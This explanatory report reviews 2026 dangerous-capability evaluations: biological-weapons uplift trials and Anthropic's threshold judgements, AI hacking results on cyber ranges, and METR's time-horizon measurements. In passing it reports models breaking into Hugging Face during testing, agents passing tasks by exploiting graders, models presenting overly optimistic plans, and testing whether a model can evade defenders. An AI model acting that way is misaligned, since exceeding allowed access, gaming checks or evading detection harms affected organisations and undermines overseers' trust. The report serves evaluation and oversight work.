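A written plan earns marks for each correct part, but a laboratory procedure can fail because of one mistake. Help with a single step therefore has a small effect on the final result. Among those who finished the trial, AI appeared to make people 1.28 times as likely to grow cells successfully. If that effect were real, AI had no other effect, and the steps were independent, the overall success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 8.4%. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

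Novices may also fail to notice bad advice. When Anthropic had people test Mythos 5.1 in 2026, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A wrong answer that would only lower the score on a written test can waste days of work in a laboratory, and the novice may not know which instruction was wrong.

A laboratory trial can also be misleading, partly because it supplies a ready laboratory, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. Ho and Berg pointed out that a trial may overstate uplift if the task is too easy, and understate it because participants have less time and motivation than a determined attacker.

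### Mythos 5.1 and the threshold for new weapons

Anthropic now uses the name CB-1 for the ability to help people with basic training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. By 2026 it was asking the harder question of whether a model had crossed a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

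In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons among recent changes to its policy, so Anthropic may not have judged successive models by the same standard.

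Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. It has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone with stronger safeguards. Access to Mythos is limited to vetted users. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Experts had developed attack scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

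The results of one planning exercise are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise in this exercise. That is close to what CB-2 describes, but the task was defensive and the specialists were not world-leading.

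Anthropic pointed to Mythos 5.1's weaknesses to explain why it had not crossed the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. Some of its quantities were guesses or wrong by a factor of ten, and it occasionally misreported published findings. Better prompts and tools reduced some of these faults, but not the lack of new ideas. The testers mostly used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspected that the faults were worse in that version, which slightly lowered its confidence in the result.

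Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but they objected to how much the conclusion depended on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Even if three independent experts all withhold the top rating, the 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would give it is 63%. With ten experts, the bound is 26%.

The reviewers also questioned a test in which the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, the model beat at least three quarters of them at both parts of the task, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and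 the people's time at $150 to $250 an hour, which means the people had several times more resources in dollar terms.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5.1 could have done better. Its results improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight reports from an older model's attempts. Because the budget and the reports changed together, it is unclear which helped. More compute alone might not have changed the decision, because Anthropic considers success on this task necessary but far from sufficient for designing new agents.

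The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an independent judgement. Outsiders helped with the tests, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task. But Anthropic reported no outside assessment of its overall conclusion on chemical and biological risk, although it had one from the research organisation METR on the model's ability to automate AI research. A third party could review the unpublished evidence and publish only its conclusion, which would protect sensitive details. Such a review would be particularly valuable when the decision rests on judgement and the company making it has a commercial interest in the answer.

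Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than it used for weaker models, again acting before it had concluded that the model had crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit. Developers would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Outsiders would learn more from these levels than from a simple "not crossed", if someone can measure the bottlenecks.

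### The next model, and the same question

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The new Mythos scored 85% on a protein-design test, up from 79% for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's model page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the model's system card, quoted results from two new 16-hour exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's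 decision but asked what score would have changed it. He doubted that this testing would catch a dangerous model in advance, because each version improves a little and somebody may suddenly find a way around the remaining weaknesses.

### Trials that would give a clearer answer

Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models would help most with the lower threshold. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, since they are too expensive to repeat for each release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, that means roughly 45 people per group to detect a fivefold increase, but about 440 to detect a doubling. The paper also recommends a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether people add anything or merely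 pass on its output. This is possible for written plans, but for bench work the AI would need robots or remote laboratories.

Between human trials, developers could estimate a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes this, along with running new human trials when the estimate crosses a set level. Fitting such a formula would take many comparable trials, but companies have so far used different tasks and scoring rules. A shared set of tasks would therefore be more useful than another private test at each company.

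For CB-2, Anthropic could state in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. One possible result is that graders who don't know who wrote the plans cannot tell generalists using the model from world-leading specialists. The crop exercise came fairly close to this, but five teams were too few to show whether the difference in expertise had disappeared or was just too small to detect.

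## Claude Mythos Preview and hacking: testing a developer's claim of danger

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available, because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

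Anthropic said it had found a danger in Claude Mythos Preview, whereas it had acted on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule one out. A claim to have found a danger ought to be easier to check, since one real success shows that a model can do at least that much. But most outsiders could not try Mythos Preview, and Anthropic kept most of its findings secret while the software flaws remained unfixed.

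### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic's claim covers two skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack, for example one that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's computer. Many flaws never become working attacks. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but they think it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

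An attacker does not always need both skills. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, another Anthropic study (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), notes that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that are public but that many users have not yet patched. Somebody else has already found those flaws, so a model that improved only at exploiting them would still make attacks easier.

### What Anthropic published

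Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

They also ran Mythos Preview and two older models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Each older model caused roughly 250 to 275 minor crashes and one more serious one. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes, a little over twice as many, and took complete control of the program in ten cases, which neither older model did. Its advantage was much larger in turning crashes into attacks than in causing them.

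Anthropic could say little about most of the new flaws because over 99% were still unpatched, so it offered two other kinds of evidence. First, expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. That is reassuring about those reports but less so about the thousands of others, because Anthropic sent reviewers the most severe cases first. Second, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of unreleased reports. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that does not reveal a document's contents but lets anyone check, once the document is published, that it existed in April and has not changed since. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's owner about the flaw. The hashes prevent the company from inventing discoveries afterwards, but readers cannot judge the flaws until the reports are published.

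### The UK institute's tests

AISI tested the model directly, which partly answers the complaint that outsiders could not. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run. No model had completed a challenge at that level before April 2025.

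These challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack needs dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

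AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported its results, along with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

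Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally likely to finish The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about a quarter of the time. The scores are also lower bounds, because performance was still rising when the models reached the token limit. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but this is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first.

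### Attacks that nobody is trying to stop

The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network and few of the defensive tools that companies use. A model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

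Suppose that each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. A model that would otherwise finish six times in ten would finish about once in nine attempts. If the chance of an alert were 1% per step, it would finish more than four times in ten. Real steps are not equally risky, and real defenders sometimes miss alerts, but the outcome depends heavily on the chance of an alert, which the simulation did not measure.

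Counting the alarms that the model would have set off would not fully solve the problem, because a model with no reason to avoid detection may set off more alarms than it needs to. Testers have to give it a reason to avoid detection to find out whether it can.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the index is stronger evidence that both models were ahead of the trend than of how far apart they were.

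Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, so this result supports only that half of Anthropic's claim. The result also concerns how far ahead of schedule the model arrived. A model with the same abilities would have been just as dangerous on schedule, although defenders would have had longer to prepare.

### Better searching, or more searching?

At first, the evidence suggested a large rise in the discovery of software flaws. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws publicly recorded for 21 organisations whose software Mythos Preview had helped to secure. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though Mozilla was a Glasswing partner and had received free credits.

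But the organisations had started searching much harder when they got the new model. The number of flaws found is roughly the amount of searching multiplied by the number found per unit of searching. In May the total was 3.6 times the baseline. If the organisations had tripled their searching, a model that found just 20% more flaws per unit would explain the whole rise. If they had increased it tenfold, they were finding fewer flaws per unit than before, as might happen once the easy ones had gone. The count fits either case, and Epoch AI did not have the spending figures needed to choose between them.

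Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. They might not have found these flaws unaided, because a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has picked out the right code. Separately, AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of one of its systems, and every model found something worth patching.

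The developers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the older tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. That is plausible, but a program with few flaws left is a poor test for comparing tools, because an excellent tool and a good one will both find almost nothing.

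Firefox's security fixes are some evidence in the other direction. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, estimates in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Firefox's fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March 2026, after the introduction of new scaffolding and Opus 4.6. In April there were 423, more than 200 of which came from using Mythos Preview. He concludes that the scaffolding and the new model both made a large difference. But the number of runs may also have risen in April, so this comparison has the same weakness.

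A controlled experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same scaffolding and identical copies of the same programs, and run each model at a small budget and a large one. Reviewers who did not know which model wrote each report would then confirm the flaws and remove duplicates. The difference between the models at the same budget would be the gain from the better model, and the difference between budgets for the same model would be the gain from more searching. The researchers should also record the reviewers' time, because Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's main advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better.

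The experiment by Carlini and colleagues on 7,000 entry points came closest to this. They gave each model the same number of runs, but not necessarily the same budget, and counted crashes instead of confirmed flaws. A better version would be affordable. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. At that price, running two models on ten programs would cost about $400,000, or 0.4% of the Glasswing credits.

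### The sceptics' case

Many critics thought in April that Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus quoted a security specialist who found the announcement overhyped. The specialist pointed out that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear, but did not doubt all the results. Marcus also relayed the concern that outsiders cannot tell a real warning from marketing, since a reputation for building dangerously powerful models can help a company sell them. He still gave Anthropic credit for holding the model back.

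The sceptics then gained a more specific argument from GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and which OpenAI had launched without a catastrophe. If the two models were about equally capable, it was hard to see why Mythos Preview needed a $100 million programme to protect the world's software.

Epoch AI found two explanations for the similar scores. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used nearly saturated benchmarks, which could not show a large difference in skill. Mythos Preview stood out on harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview could run code of its own choosing in 21 cases. No other model managed this with the standard scaffolding,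 though one managed it twice with a private scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models on this test, but ExploitBench's creators, who do not work for Anthropic, checked the results.

Wiblin replies that if GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking, Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic suggested, but dangerous abilities were spreading faster, which is a reason for more concern. He also thinks the lack of a visible disaster was weak evidence, because safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to change their methods, and many break-ins stay hidden.

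The sceptics were right about the most dramatic claims. Wiblin called the model "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" and later withdrew the phrase. He noted that Anthropic had not published enough to show that the model could break into fully patched versions of all the main operating systems. It might find serious flaws in each system but be unable to combine enough of those flaws to get in. The sceptics have a weak case on exploit development, because results from several independent test-makers agree with Anthropic's.

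### Tests that lasted a few months

Mythos Preview had mostly saturated Anthropic's hacking benchmarks by the time the company announced it. It also completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow hacking tests on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not determine the longest task it could handle. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July that Armadin, a company that attacks its clients' systems to test them, had found public benchmarks "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin co-founder David Slater thought the field was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

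Researchers built several harder tests in 2026. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require complete exploits, whereas many older tests required only proof that a flaw existed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides simulated networks that anyone can use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which tests models on current commercial products with no planted flaws.

| Test | Targets | Results |
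|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in a browser engine | Mythos Preview ran its own code in 21; GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in widely used software | Mythos Preview exploited 157 within two hours; Opus 4.6 exploited 15 |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | GPT-6 Astra solved 86; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |

ExploitBench lasted about four months before Astra got a perfect score, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported in September. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the software flaws in the test during training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. On this version, Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two previously unknown flaws. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's whole lead over the older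 model, though it may have contributed to the perfect score.

Tests built from old flaws will keep having this problem. FrontierCyber avoids most of it by using current products, and it can still measure improvement, since neither model solved any of its hardest challenges. But its targets change whenever a manufacturer fixes something, so testers have to run old and new models on the same snapshot, as Irregular did.

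### Later models and better-defended targets

Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version came with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. In October, Anthropic also moved from a single restricted programme to three levels of access for security professionals.

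Whether these models can defeat good defences depends partly on how testers define "good". OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, testing the same model, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both statements may be true, because the two companies did not use a shared definition of "hardened". Readers would learn more from a list of the defences that were switched on than from that word.

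In September the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a defended corporate network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos completed the hardest version of the test, in which the attacker starts with no stolen password. But Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th on its own, rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen added scaffolding built for attacks. If that result is correct, restricting access to the best model gives less protection than the original ranking implies. Booz Allen was selling a product to stop such attacks, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

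AISI addressed part of the gap in its own tests with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models, with their safeguards disabled, had captured the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above 77% on this network. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

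Zero Energy is much better evidence about defended networks than The Last Ones, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its main limits. The network's computers ran automated protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but the lack of neglected systems probably made it harder.

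The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice does not depend on how the models would do against the best security teams, because many organisations have much weaker protection.

There is also at least one real case, in which models broke into Hugging Face in July while, according to OpenAI, they were being tested on ExploitGym. This shows that AI models can get into a working company's network without anyone intending it. However, a single break-in cannot show how often similar attempts would succeed. It also does not show what customers could have done with those models, because OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

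Testers should next repeat the Zero Energy attacks with a security team on duty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, which cost $168, took 15.4 hours, so a team that noticed the intrusion early would have had most of that time to stop it. Testers could tell the model that detection would end the attempt, then record when the defenders first noticed it and how far the model had got by then. They should run the same exercise with professional human attackers, with and without the model's help. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a person, which may be the more immediate danger for organisations that already face skilled attackers.

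## METR's time horizon: when models outgrow the test

Most tests give a model a percentage and eventually become saturated, as several hacking tests did in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, chose a unit with no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's chart of horizons against release dates became some of the best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress. But METR has a limited supply of long tasks, and in 2026 the best models began to exhaust it.

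### From human hours to a curve

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If nobody produces a usable time, someone with relevant expertise estimates how long the task takes.

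An AI agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and an automatic grader passes or fails each attempt. METR's staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit supplies two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

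horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099 hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. People often misread it as the time the model works alone, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for a day and a half, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with someone who has little background on the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer.

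The 50% success rate is an average, and a model can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length while failing consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the estimate loosens at the top

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks can show that a model above that point has a long time horizon, but they can't determine its length.

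Part of the reason is that the curve is shallow. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, a curve with the same slope would cross 50% at about 24 hours. If it were 40%, the curve would cross at about 6 hours. METR has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A success rate measured on 31 independent tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so errors large enough to double or halve the horizon are common.

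Tasks shorter and longer than a model's horizon both help constrain the fitted curve. Weaker models have plenty of each, but the strongest have few or no tasks longer than their horizon. METR found that adding long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5. With 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. With 31 such tasks, it was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12 hours.

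Results near the limit also depend heavily on how the analyst treats the data. In a note from March 2026, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. This happened because a few careless failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Removing them made it steeper, and there was little data on long tasks to limit the change.

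Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the Opus 4.6 estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five tasks that mostly involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

### Uncertain human times

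The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. METR had successful human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because somebody overestimated them, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction for this lowers the Opus 4.6 figure by 25–40%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%. Applying the correction and also dropping the public tasks gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

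Other corrections raise the horizons instead. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to that length. But a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these failures raised horizons by 28–47%. The same analysis found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

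So the data cannot show whether Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours or 15. If a policy required new safeguards at, say, 10 hours, nobody could tell from METR's measurements whether the model had reached that threshold.

### Is a longer task always harder for an AI?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. In their version,

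ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ, and θ = f(log₂ t) + variation between tasks

where α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty for AI, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method forces f to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, which can bend where the data do.

The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI, a half-hour task in METR's set is barely harder than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two jumps look the same on the chart. The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures tried. They also moved the horizons of some models, mainly those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, outside METR's original 95%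 intervals.

That correction matters little for current models, but it matters for longer tasks because nobody knows the shape of f, the time-to-difficulty curve, beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, horizons will jump even if the models change little, and if they are far harder, progress will appear to stall. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the curve alongside the horizons so that readers can see where it bends.

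They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's original chart, so the chart may be a good record of how models have improved at these tasks even if nobody should take the hours literally.

### The trend holds up better than the levels

Most of these errors barely change the growth rate. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth either, and their model doesn't use release dates, so it can't have created the trend.

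The choice of tasks and of starting date matters more. METR compared its original task set with the larger one:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using older results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon has kept doubling, probably faster since 2024, but estimates of the recent doubling time differ by weeks. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and recent growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks would also make growth look slower or faster than it was. Still, a danger threshold based on the rate of AI progress would use the more reliable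 part of METR's evidence.

### The November 2026 update

METR's next large update came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of skills that could speed up AI research. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That doubling time, roughly 110 days, is within the range of METR's January estimates for recent models, so it isn't evidence of a new acceleration. The reported horizon also agrees fairly well with older results, since seven months of growth at that rate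 from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would give about 46 hours.

The models did worse when the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

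Accounts of the design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The rating and the staff's verdict could both be right if a model could clear METR's bar without being useful in practice. In that case, models have improved quickly at designing evaluations, but not yet enough to save METR any work.

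Measurement is getting harder partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR's older tasks were designed to be checked that way. One of the method's main authors at METR pointed out in an earlier note on its limits that anything a computer can grade can also serve as training material. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to make gradable tasks more realistic than the ones developers already train on. Tasks without a clear right answer avoid this problem, but people have to grade them and may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

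### Tidy tasks and real work

Several comparisons suggest that horizons on METR's tasks overstate what models can do in ordinary jobs. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned them than on METR's original ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR had also found earlier that scores fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

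Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR figures were extrapolated from another index of model ability, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate, which is too large a gap to attribute to timing errors.

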